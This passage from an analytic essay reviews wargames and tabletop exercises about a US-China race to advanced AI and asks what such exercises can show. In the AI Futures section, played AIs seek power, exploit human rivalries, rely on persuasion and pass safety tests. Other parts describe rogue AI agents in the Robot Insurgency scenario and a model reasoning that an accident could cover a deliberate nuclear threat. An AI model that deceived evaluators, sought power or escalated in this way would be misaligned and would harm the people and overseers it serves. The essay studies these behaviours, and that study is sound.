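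In the game, Tencent keeps its promise, but the Chinese government uses a policy action to hack Alphabet. The dice roll succeeds, and the hackers find and copy Alphabet's secret project. The American government, with an election coming, has spent its turn on the campaign and on visas for AI researchers. Both companies now have the technology, but one piece of safety research is still missing. If each company's system has a 70 percent chance of being safe and both companies deploy, the chance that both systems are safe is 49 percent.

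In the real games, too, more than one team often finished on the last turn. Each team then rolled separately for safety, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad ending.

#### What happened in the 43 games

When research was public, the companies almost always raced. They often told governments that safety was important but put most of their own effort into the next discovery. Toward the end, they rushed to fill the gaps in safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. Stealing models or research secrets was one of the most common moves in the game.

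In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy radically transformative AI the choice to wait. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people who understand the danger will stop. It isn't conclusive, since a player who would personally wait may think the head of Alphabet would not, and the rules give each team something to win, though real executives and presidents also have something to win.

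In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the other from building advanced AI, and a few games escalated to nuclear weapons. Players usually took sides by nationality, and those running the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat together and planned as one team without being told to. Fighting never improved the outcome. It damaged data centres, set back safety research and gave everyone a reason to hurry.

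Some of these attacks happened even though the leading side had done its safety work well. The losing side feared having to live under the winner's values permanently, and an AI that worked as intended would make this more likely. So the two sides could have agreed about every technical risk and still gone to war.

Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. The facilitator could then ask each party, in secret, whether it was complying or cheating. Cheating was easier when the parties had put less effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated. Deals that players rushed to draft at the end often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting.

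Good endings nearly always required coordination. They were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over several turns and agreed on strict verification. Players who paused before reaching the most advanced AI also often avoided catastrophe, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that such pauses are less realistic.

These pauses succeeded, yet no team delayed deployment, probably because it is easier to pause before the system has been built. A team that pauses before the discovery gives up only a possible gain, while a team that already has the system must leave it switched off as rivals catch up or steal it.

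#### The players and the rules

Players portrayed the Chinese government as steady, predictable and at least as serious about safety as the American one. Most players were from Europe and the United States. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were fully online. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not list players' nationalities, so some Chinese nationals may have taken part. But the games were company workshops, courses and conference sessions, and none brought American and Chinese delegations together.

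Many players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The facilitators add that a player can portray a leader confidently but inaccurately, and that even Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one.

The rules also made China more likely to behave consistently. Every second turn, dice and circumstances decided an American presidential election, and a change from a Democrat to a Republican was usually very disruptive to trust and agreements. The Chinese team had no equivalent. The American team also had to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, representing resistance in Congress or the courts, while nationalisation was easier in China. The facilitators' finding that China behaved more consistently therefore partly reflects their own view of the two political systems.

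The same three people helped design the game, ran it and interpreted the results. They filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. A fourth author, who had not run any of the games, led the session in which they compared their recollections.

#### What the facilitators concluded

Running the games made the facilitators more worried about war, especially one that starts because one side sees that the other is about to deploy radically transformative AI. They came to think that a good outcome often depends on an earlier agreement that lets both democratic and non-democratic states keep their autonomy, whichever side develops such AI first. Although they are committed to Western values, they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement, since it would be far better than a global catastrophe.

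In the earlier table of payoffs, a government that is careful while the other goes fast gets 0. A believable guarantee of autonomy would raise that payoff, say to 2.5. A government that gains only 3 by going fast alone should then be careful whatever the other does. One that gains 5 would still go fast if it expected the other to be careful. The guarantee removes the fear of being careful alone, and it might also slightly reduce the temptation to go fast alone, because the winner would have promised not to dominate.

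The facilitators recognize that under their proposal, a state that had won the race could still break its word. They think that to prevent this, the parties would have to build safeguards into the AI systems themselves and let others check them. This requires much more than common understanding, because states would have to open their most sensitive projects to outsiders.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

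In the standard format of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours and advise the president, usually playing his most senior security officials. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis, and they discuss what the United States should do. In the second, they learn how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. RAND's designers write both turns beforehand, so AI progress and accidents follow a script. No Chinese team responds to the players' moves. The exercises are useful for finding out what American advisers would recommend and why, but they cannot show whether China would go along with it.

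Rich Girven of the RAND team counts 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations and says it has helped prepare international partners, among others. Not every scenario is about a race. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions in which 119 participants dealt with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus.

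#### Two Moonshots

The scenario closest to a race is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times and reported on in October 2025. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. In the second, a leading American company announces that its system has passed what it considers the threshold for AGI and asks the government for direct support.

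Predd and colleagues found that players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity advised speeding up American development or holding back China's. Players who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an entente, an understanding between rivals, for longer-term security.

Although the players had all heard the same briefing, they disagreed about whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and this affected how much risk they would accept. Players who believed in such an advantage more seriously considered options that might destabilise relations with China. They also wanted a faster, more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

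This supports the first premise, because beliefs about the technology, whether right or wrong, influenced who wanted to race. It gives less support to the second, because the players still disagreed after two hours with the same information and the same crisis, even though the group included no Chinese officials. The players did want the government to be able to judge quickly how long a first-mover advantage would last. A good answer might do more to settle their disagreement than more discussion would.

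China's plans are fixed in this scenario. The players may doubt whether AGI is feasible in twelve months, but they respond to a Chinese state project to build it, and there is little sign of such a project in reality. RAND has a good reason to write the scenario this way, since governments need plans for unlikely events. But an official who has spent an afternoon responding to such a project may find it easier to believe that one exists.

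#### Robot Insurgency

In a second scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, players had a stronger reason to cooperate with China. A massive cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure in the United States and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur around the world. In the first turn, nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents that no one controls carried out the attack. The agents are still spreading and have begun to take over factories.

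*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' policy towards China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The players saw that they could not mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

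The participants looked for steps that would make sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that the attack might have compromised. They also wanted better tools for tracing an AI attack to its source. If a Chinese team had taken part, they might have asked it whether China was under attack too, and then had to decide whether to believe the answer. The US and Chinese governments promised an incident channel for roughly this situation in September 2026.

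Of the 50 players in the four sessions, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The published description of the groups mentions no Chinese nationals. In both scenarios the players advised an American president, so even a Chinese participant would have had to argue from the US government's point of view.

### Who has to want a pause

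The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, runs a tabletop exercise in which players represent the United States, China, the leading AI companies, Europe and people who work on AI safety. Another player represents the AI systems, draws their goals from a set of possibilities and pursues those goals for the rest of the game. Some of the possible goals match what the developers want, some conflict with it and some are mixed.

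Much of what follows comes from one participant's informal online post about two runs with different assumptions. Each set of assumptions was tried only once, and the outcomes might have been different with other players. The players' identities are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were Chinese.

In one run, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered an AI takeover and American dominance equally unacceptable, and everyone else behaved roughly as the players expected them to in reality. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

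The player attributes the difference to what each government could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and influence, so it could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose. When the Americans proposed a pause, China had reason to accept almost any terms that gave it a share in the future. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In the other run, China sought the pause but had nothing to offer the United States, which was ahead and did not fear a takeover.

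In the earlier payoff table, both governments had the same payoffs, and convincing only one of them of the danger changed nothing. In these two runs, a worried government could get its rival to cooperate if it was ahead, because the rival had little hope of winning anyway, but not if it was behind. If that holds beyond the game, American beliefs about the danger matter more than Chinese ones for as long as the United States stays ahead, and an exercise that persuades only the Chinese participants would achieve little.

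The result may be partly due to how China played. The scenario started about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time for diplomacy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, thought China could have been bolder, and the organisers would like to see whether China can win by pressing for a deal from the start.

#### When somebody plays the AI

In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll determines whether an AI is dangerous, while the RAND exercise includes a dangerous AI in its script. In the AI Futures exercise, the dangerous AI is an opponent that can wait for the humans to quarrel. A player reports that the AIs used every human conflict to advance their own goals. By then, everyone of strategic importance had AI advisers and could hardly do without them.

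In the run that the AIs won, they relied mainly on persuasion. Companies tested their systems for blatantly harmful behaviour and found none, because this AI sought power but had ethical limits that kept it from such behaviour. The player doubts that real systems will be as persuasive as the ones in the game.

If an AI can exploit the rivalry between two countries, the risk of disaster rises with their distrust of each other, which makes it harder for them to judge whether racing is worth the risk. The race can also turn violent before the AI does anything. In one run of the exercise, missiles destroyed data centres and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan then mattered even more, because each month of its chip production was larger relative to the computing power that remained.

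### When players cooperated

| Exercise | Who spoke for China | Cooperation | What stood in the way | Before or after a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising, 43 games | Mostly Western players | Agreements to slow down or develop jointly in a few games | Secret cheating, theft, elections, fear of living under the winner | Early deals did best, and last-minute ones usually failed |
| Two Moonshots, six runs | Nobody | Some players recommended an entente | Fear of falling behind | Before any accident |
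| Robot Insurgency, four runs | Nobody | Players wanted Chinese help against a rogue AI | Not knowing who had attacked | After the attack |
| AI Futures, American-led pause, one run | Unnamed players | A pause that held | Nothing serious | Before AI escaped control |
| AI Futures, Chinese-led proposal, one run | Unnamed players | No pause | An American government that did not fear a takeover | No deal |

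Cooperation was easier when a government could speak for its companies. In Intelligence Rising, governments usually initiated it after nationalising a developer or forming a partnership with one. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese ones. Beijing has less reason to trust an American promise if Washington cannot say what its own companies are doing, and the same problem affects the incident channel on a smaller scale.

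Secrecy caused much of the instability in games of Intelligence Rising. The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power often unsettled a game more than building up armed forces. They suggest this is because everyone can see an army growing, while a team can add to its cyber power in private. Secret research had a similar effect when spies exposed it late in the game, with one turn left for the other side to react.

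The games also suggest that the best time for a deal is before a crisis, though the motive for one is often strongest after the crisis begins. In Intelligence Rising, governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared, and some acted firmly on safety early on but later turned to other issues. The players in Robot Insurgency were willing to work with China against a rogue AI, but it had been spreading for a week by the time they knew what they were facing. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem among European players, who wanted international cooperation but saw that negotiations were too slow once the crisis had begun.

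A small crisis might give the United States and China a reason to negotiate while there is still time. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been such a crisis, since the two governments promised the incident channel two months later. These games offer little guidance on how large a crisis would have to be to have this effect.

The exercises also don't settle how China would behave, because their designers made different assumptions about it. In Two Moonshots, China stakes 200 billion dollars on AGI. In Intelligence Rising, it is a cautious partner that keeps its companies under control. In the American-led AI Futures run, it accepts a pause because it expects to lose the race. The success of that pause depends heavily on China's expecting to lose. A Chinese player who shared Cai Cuihong's objection to safety rules defined by the United States alone might have rejected the American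 offer.

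## What the result of an exercise can and cannot show

In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team about to deploy the most advanced AI waited because of imminent safety concerns. An official could read that as a forecast of what companies will do, and a planner could read it as a warning not to rely on anyone waiting. A teacher would want to know whether the players now think differently about racing. The second premise, that exercises correct mistaken beliefs, depends on such a change, which a record of who raced and who waited doesn't show.

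### Forecasts, discoveries and changed minds

Using an exercise as a forecast requires evidence that players choose as the real decision-makers would. The best evidence would be a long record of games whose organisers wrote down predictions and later compared them with events, including the predictions that were wrong. The officials who played the Sigma games saw gradual escalation fail before it failed in Vietnam, but people remember those games because they turned out right. Nobody can compile such a record for games about a race to AGI, because no such race has finished.

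A single game is useful if even one player thinks of a move that the designers had overlooked and that is possible outside the game. In the Green-Land exercise, the players realised that nobody would believe an honest explanation of an accident. Readers can assess the reasoning without knowing how many other groups would have reached the same conclusion, but a discovery like this does not show how likely the situation is to occur.

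To show that an exercise changed minds, the organisers have to question the players before and after it, put the same questions to similar people who spent the time differently, and ideally ask everybody again some months later. Even then, the players' new beliefs may be no more accurate than their old ones. Two Moonshots, for example, might strengthen a mistaken belief that China has a state project to build AGI. To show that an exercise corrected a belief, somebody has to know the truth or have a good substitute for it.

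### How much repetition proves

According to PolicyEd, the Hoover Institution's teaching site, a good analytic game (one meant to answer a question) has enough players and enough runs, among other qualities. Runs are hard to arrange because each needs a new group of experts for hours or days.

Suppose ten groups play a game that can end in a race or a pause, and all ten race. If the chance of a pause in any one run is *q*, the chance of no pauses in ten runs is (1 − *q*)^10. When *q* is 10 percent, this is about 35 percent, so ten races in a row would be unremarkable. It falls to 5 percent when *q* reaches about 26 percent. At 95 percent confidence, ten races in a row are therefore consistent with pauses in up to about 26 percent of runs.

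For *n* runs the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Runs, all with the same outcome | The other outcome may still occur in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of runs |
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 43 | 7% |
| 59 | 5% |

The American-led pause in the AI Futures exercise, which players tried once, belongs in the first row. RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times and Two Moonshots six times, so even if all the groups had agreed, the results would have left much uncertain.

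These limits apply only to other groups of the same kind playing under the same rules, not to a president. If the rules make a pause nearly impossible, a thousand runs will all end in a race and the limit will shrink to 0.3 percent, but no one will have learned anything about governments. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) compares this kind of repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise but wrong answer.

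### Why players may not act like governments

The designers' assumptions are the usual source of bias in an exercise's result. In Intelligence Rising, they helped to make China look steadier than the United States. A designer can test an assumption by changing it, keeping everything else the same and playing again. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, write that most of the supposedly analytic games they have reviewed lacked enough baseline runs for such a comparison.

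The players are usually volunteers, and people who spend a day discussing AI disasters probably worry about them more than their colleagues do. This difference matters a lot if the exercise is used as a forecast, but less if it is meant to change minds and the volunteers are the people the organisers want to persuade.

Players also face no real consequences for their decisions. It is hard to say in which direction this biases the results. League and Dawson think that games give players a strong bias towards action, which would make escalation too common, since a real president can spend a week doing nothing and a player with two hours cannot. But it is also easier to be generous in a game, where a player can offer China half the American lead without having to face Congress.

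Finally, players pick up cues about what the organisers want, which psychologists call demand characteristics. These cues are obvious at a joint exercise, because the hosts have invited both sides to find common dangers and a player who announces a wish to win would seem rude. The players whom Lu Chuanying heard calling for a human in the loop may all have believed in it, but they would probably have called for it even if they hadn't. Questionnaires have the same weakness, since someone who has just spent two days as the organisers' guest is unlikely to write that they learned nothing.

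### Experts and language models in the same crisis

If language models could replace the players, organizers would not be limited to ten runs. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a tabletop exercise on AI incidents that takes a small group of people twenty minutes or more. A model playing the whole group finished it in under a minute.

An experiment at Stanford University in 2024 tested whether AI models make the same choices as people. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) describe a crisis game between the United States and China, played by 214 national security experts in 48 teams. They then used three of OpenAI's models to simulate teams in the same crisis. The Hoover Institution's archive lists the game as AI Gone Awry. It ran from August 2023 to November 2024 with people from government, the military, industry and universities, according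 to *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024).

The players' briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, sets the crisis in 2026. An American carrier group is near Taiwan, and Chinese maritime militia boats are crowding a destroyer that has trouble steering. When a helicopter brings more security personnel, the militia fires at it with light weapons but hits nobody. The American commander asks permission to switch on a new AI defence system that can pick targets and fire by itself. Letting it do so improves combat effectiveness by 25 to 30 percent, but no one has used the system in a crisis. The players are deputy cabinet officials who advise the president. His priorities, in order, are protecting American lives, protecting the ships and avoiding escalation.

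In the second move, the president has used the weapon regardless of what the players advised, and it has malfunctioned and killed members of the militia. The players must plan what to do next. All the players are on the American side, and China's behaviour is scripted.

The researchers randomly varied whether the briefing described the weapon as highly accurate, whether the crew had much training, and whether China then tried to escalate or to preserve the status quo. This is the best feature of the design, because all the teams share the designers' other assumptions, so any difference between the groups comes from the factors that were varied or from chance. China's behaviour changed what the experts chose. The weapon's accuracy and the crew's training made no detectable difference, although 48 teams are too few to rule out a modest one.

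Each model simulated 80 games with teams of six, and also wrote the team members' conversation. The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did. It also shows how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it did in the first.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
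|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | 100% | 86% |

Lamparth and colleagues call this considerable agreement at a high level, and the models' choices resembled the experts' far more than random ones. But "about as often" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, and the oldest model did best by this measure. The differences also involved actions that matter in a crisis. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing than the experts to let the AI system choose targets. All three models were also more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive.

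The models responded oddly to instructions. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was avoiding escalation. But none of the models chose significantly differently when all the players on a team were described as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when told to argue.

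A model that plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way cannot show how a Chinese admiral's choices would differ from an American's. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to write better discussions, but doubted that further training would make the models' strategic preferences predictable. All three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment is now useful mainly as an example of how to make such a comparison.

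### Games that only models play

Lamparth and colleagues, drawing on the historical literature, report that when the American military replaced human players with computer models in early wargames, play became more "rational" and nuclear use rose. Payne (2026) also found a great deal of nuclear use by much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence*.

Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead fictional nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides chose at the same time, from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 percent of games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. A nuclear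 move led the opponent to step back only a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. It lost every match against the other models when there was no deadline, but won three-quarters of its matches when there was. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios they came with.

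League and Dawson expected something similar when they set two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, against each other over an old border dispute, but the models carried out nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. The models had set their own aims in both versions. In a third version, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

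League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also let players write their moves freely, whereas Payne's gave them a list, so they do not know which difference mattered. They suspect it was the goal players were given. Payne's records lend this some support, since he told a player in some scenarios that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited the phrase as a reason to press its advantage. If they are right, the 95 percent figure largely reflects the design of the game. They estimate that a few hundred runs with a single model would settle the question.

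The same doubt applies to the human players who raced in Intelligence Rising. We would probably learn more from letting some groups set their own aims than from running another 43 games under the existing rules.

Researchers have also run the same tests on American and Chinese models. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, which the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies published before the May 2026 Beijing summit, describes a benchmark with 66,473 data points. Qwen2, a Chinese model, picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time. The American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory, followed by the Chinese model DeepSeek. In a follow-up with seven models, DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 10 percent of crisis scenarios. DeepSeek and Qwen chose to threaten nuclear use about 20 percent of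 the time, more often than the other models.

CSIS concludes that Chinese models, and DeepSeek in particular, are the underlying problem. The nuclear results support this, but the larger benchmark doesn't, because two American models scored about the same as the Chinese model Qwen2. Several models also recommended escalation more readily to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, which would be a problem for an American president wherever the model was made. The percentages depend on the questions the researchers chose, and the benchmark's models are older than those CSIS calls recent, such as Mythos.

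A Chinese model is still no substitute for a Chinese player. League and Dawson cite research which found that when people question models in the language of a country that controls its press, the answers are more favourable to that country's government. A model playing China in Chinese might therefore repeat the official line. Models can also follow the historical record instead of responding to the game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

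Models, then, cannot yet replace people in forecasting, and Payne says that researchers must first calibrate them against human reasoning. They are more promising as a source of discoveries. In Payne's game, chance sometimes made a player's move more aggressive, and only that player was told it was an accident. Claude's output raised the possibility that its own accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Whoever designs the incident channel can prepare for a government that reasons this way, even if Claude predicts governments poorly. But models cannot replace the players in an exercise meant to change those players' minds, because the people who were supposed to learn from it would not be taking part.

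For both CSIS and League and Dawson, another reason to test models is that governments are likely to ask the models for advice in real crises. Organizers could therefore include a model as an adviser in an exercise and examine how the human players use its recommendations.

### Whether players change their minds

Nobody appears to have published a survey of players' beliefs before and after a joint American and Chinese exercise. The experts in the Stanford game filled in questionnaires before and after playing, but *Human vs. Machine* compares the teams' choices rather than changes in the players' beliefs. The available measurements of such changes concern other topics and come mostly from students.

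Beliefs about AI risk can change without any exercise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University about a book warning that advanced AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20 percent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The audience was self-selected and there was no control group, but the difference between novices and experts is a problem for Track 2 exercises, whose players are mostly experts of some kind.

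The largest study of a role-play concerns climate change. In World Climate, participants act as delegates to the UN climate negotiations and make pledges, and a computer model immediately calculates the resulting warming. In the organisers' experience, the first pledges always fall short, and participants are often surprised. Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed 2,042 people in 39 sessions, before and after play, for *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (2018). Participants knew more afterwards, felt more urgency and had a stronger desire to act, and Americans who oppose regulation of markets gained as much as the rest. Some sessions were a compulsory part of a course, which reduces the bias from people choosing to take part. But each session also includes a short lecture, so comparing the surveys cannot separate the effect of the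 role-play from that of the lecture.

World Climate can correct beliefs because its computer model closely reproduces the historical climate record, and no game about AGI has a comparable model. When a dice roll determines whether an AI is safe in Intelligence Rising, players learn the designers' estimate of the odds. The study of World Climate also found that participants became more willing to act if their sense of urgency grew, but not if they only learned more.

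*Education from inside the bunker* reports a controlled experiment by Waddington, Thomas and colleagues. They randomly assigned 141 students either to play Defcon, a video game about nuclear war, for 60 to 75 minutes or to read news articles about nuclear weapons for 45 minutes. To keep the students from guessing the purpose, the researchers told them only that the study was about depictions of violence and learning. On a scale from 12 to 60, where higher scores mean more negative attitudes to nuclear war and technology, the players' scores rose by 2.9 points and the readers' by 3.8.

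Waddington and colleagues report a statistically significant gap between the groups (p = 0.03), but the test statistic they print corresponds to a p-value of about 0.16, so reading probably worked no better than the game. They also reworded the questions between the two surveys, which may account for part of the rise in both groups. Without the reading group, people would have credited the whole change to the game. Defcon is a poor model for a diplomatic exercise, since nobody negotiates and war is inevitable. The study still gives reason to ask whether an exchange of memos would do as much as a crisis game.

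Role-play can shift attitudes in a way that reading may not. In *PeaceMaker*, a study named after a video game about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, 68 people played either the Israeli prime minister or the Palestinian president. Those who played the Palestinian president came to view Palestinians more favourably and Israelis less favourably. *Playing their game* tested the same idea with 172 people and assigned the roles at random, so that each group served as a comparison for the other. After 20 minutes of play, players' stereotypes of the two peoples had shifted in line with their roles.

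If this carries over, Americans who play China may become more sympathetic to it. That might ease suspicion, but it would not correct their view of China, because they would have heard nothing from anyone Chinese. Players who represent their own country could become more attached to its side. Schneider's mixed teams should avoid that effect.

People on one side of a conflict can learn about the other side from a game. Nicolaidou and Kampf (2024), in *Serious games, knowledge acquisition and conflict resolution*, tested 168 students before and after they played PeaceMaker. The Israeli Jews and Palestinians among them gained significantly more knowledge about the other side, while Americans and Cypriots gained more about the conflict in general. Knowing more about an opponent is not the same as trusting them, however. Nicolaidou and Kampf also describe research on the effects of such games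 as severely lacking.

A proper test of the second premise would need members of both rival groups and a control group from each. Kampf used this design with students. In that study, 90 Israeli Jews and 90 Palestinians played a simulation of the conflict, and 30 from each group did not. The American and Chinese dialogues could do something similar on a small scale. Each side can guess what the other's players think and then find out, using those players' actual views as a substitute for the truth.

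Consider a hypothetical exercise with ten players from each country. Beforehand, each Chinese player is asked in private whether they would finish all the safety tests if they ran a laboratory close to AGI and expected the Americans to finish theirs. Seven say they would. The American players guess three, on average. After a day of play, their average guess is six. A second group of Americans, who spend the day listening to talks by the same Chinese experts, guess five on average.

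Most of the error is gone, but the talks alone would have removed half of it, so the exercise accounts for only one of the three points gained. The new estimate of six in ten is also still below the two-thirds at which a government in the earlier assurance game would choose to be careful. The seven who would wait are experts at a workshop, who would not be giving the orders.

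## Whether exercises have led to agreements

The third premise of the argument for exercises is that what the players learn reaches decision-makers. If it does, it should have influenced some agreements between governments. The questions for each agreement are whether the exercise came before it, whether the players had access to decision-makers, whether the agreed text includes ideas from the exercise, and whether the agreement would have been less likely without the exercise.

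An exercise can meet the criteria of timing, access and wording without having influenced the agreement. Suppose two ministries have already drafted a promise to exchange accident reports when retired officials from both countries play a game and conclude that such reports are useful. The game comes before the signing, the players know the ministers, and the text contains their idea, but the ministers would have signed it anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the game, so the best substitute is to look at what changed shortly before the agreement and ask what else could explain it.

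### The Lima statement

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* states that five years of discussion in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue laid the groundwork for this affirmation. Colin Kahl, who led the dialogue's American team, was more cautious on the Brookings panel two months later. He said the principle was one of the areas of agreement that emerged in the talks, and that the teams were proud the presidents had endorsed it.

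An American participant in the other military dialogue told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the 2023 San Francisco summit without unofficial talks. He said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before they could recommend it to their leaders.

These claims all come from people or institutions involved in the dialogues, but the dates support them. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams first met in 2019. In April 2024, seven months before the Lima meeting, a Brookings commentary reported that the two teams agreed humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

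Others had said much the same earlier. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, an official US commission recommended in January 2021 that the main powers affirm a policy of human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and that the United States discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crises. In July 2022, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised such control in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* and called it long-standing policy.

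| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | American commission on AI | The power to "authorize employment of nuclear weapons" |
| July 2022 | France, Britain and the United States | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| April 2024 | Brookings and Tsinghua teams | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

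In 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made a global accord on the subject an official aim, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) adds that Washington was pressing both China and Russia on it before the Geneva talks. The American government therefore needed no persuading, so if the unofficial dialogue made a difference, it must have done so mainly in Beijing.

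The evidence is weakest on whether the experts influenced officials. The Tsinghua centre's chair had been a vice foreign minister, so its experts could probably get officials to listen, but there is no public account of what they told officials or how officials responded. The American experts' access to officials is easy to show, but government policy may have influenced the experts rather than the reverse. Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when it promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop", and he took over the American team after leaving office.

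The wording of the Lima sentence is some evidence that the dialogue influenced it. The 2022 promise covers "informing" a decision, so it would apply to software that warns a president of incoming missiles. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, as the experts' version did. But negotiators would also have reached the same sentence by cutting the Western text until China accepted it, and the commission's 2021 wording was already narrow.

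#### Why China agreed

Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, credits official diplomacy with the statement. He writes that it took more than a year to negotiate, partly because the Chinese distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so China would have to differ publicly from Russia to agree. Sullivan calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for official ones, and does not credit them with the statement.

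Sullivan may not know why the Chinese position changed. When a reporter asked him in Lima, he said he could not speak to China's decision-making. He said only that the two sides had not had this agreement a year earlier and now they did (The White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

Accounts of the official talks in Geneva conflict. The Japan Times (2024) reports that both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, but ThePrint reports that the talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decision-making. Perhaps the officials mentioned the danger without discussing a rule to prevent it.

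The same reporter in Lima pointed out that China had refused that autumn to sign a military AI document from a summit in Seoul, which is more useful evidence. According to the Arms Control Association, the document repeated the broad 2022 language about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. About two months later, Xi accepted the Lima sentence.

The unofficial dialogue was five years old at the time of both decisions, so it cannot by itself explain why China refused one text and accepted the other. The Lima text was narrower, involved only two countries, and gave the presidents something to announce at their last meeting. This suggests that official bargaining led to the agreement, though years of earlier discussion may have made China more willing to bargain.

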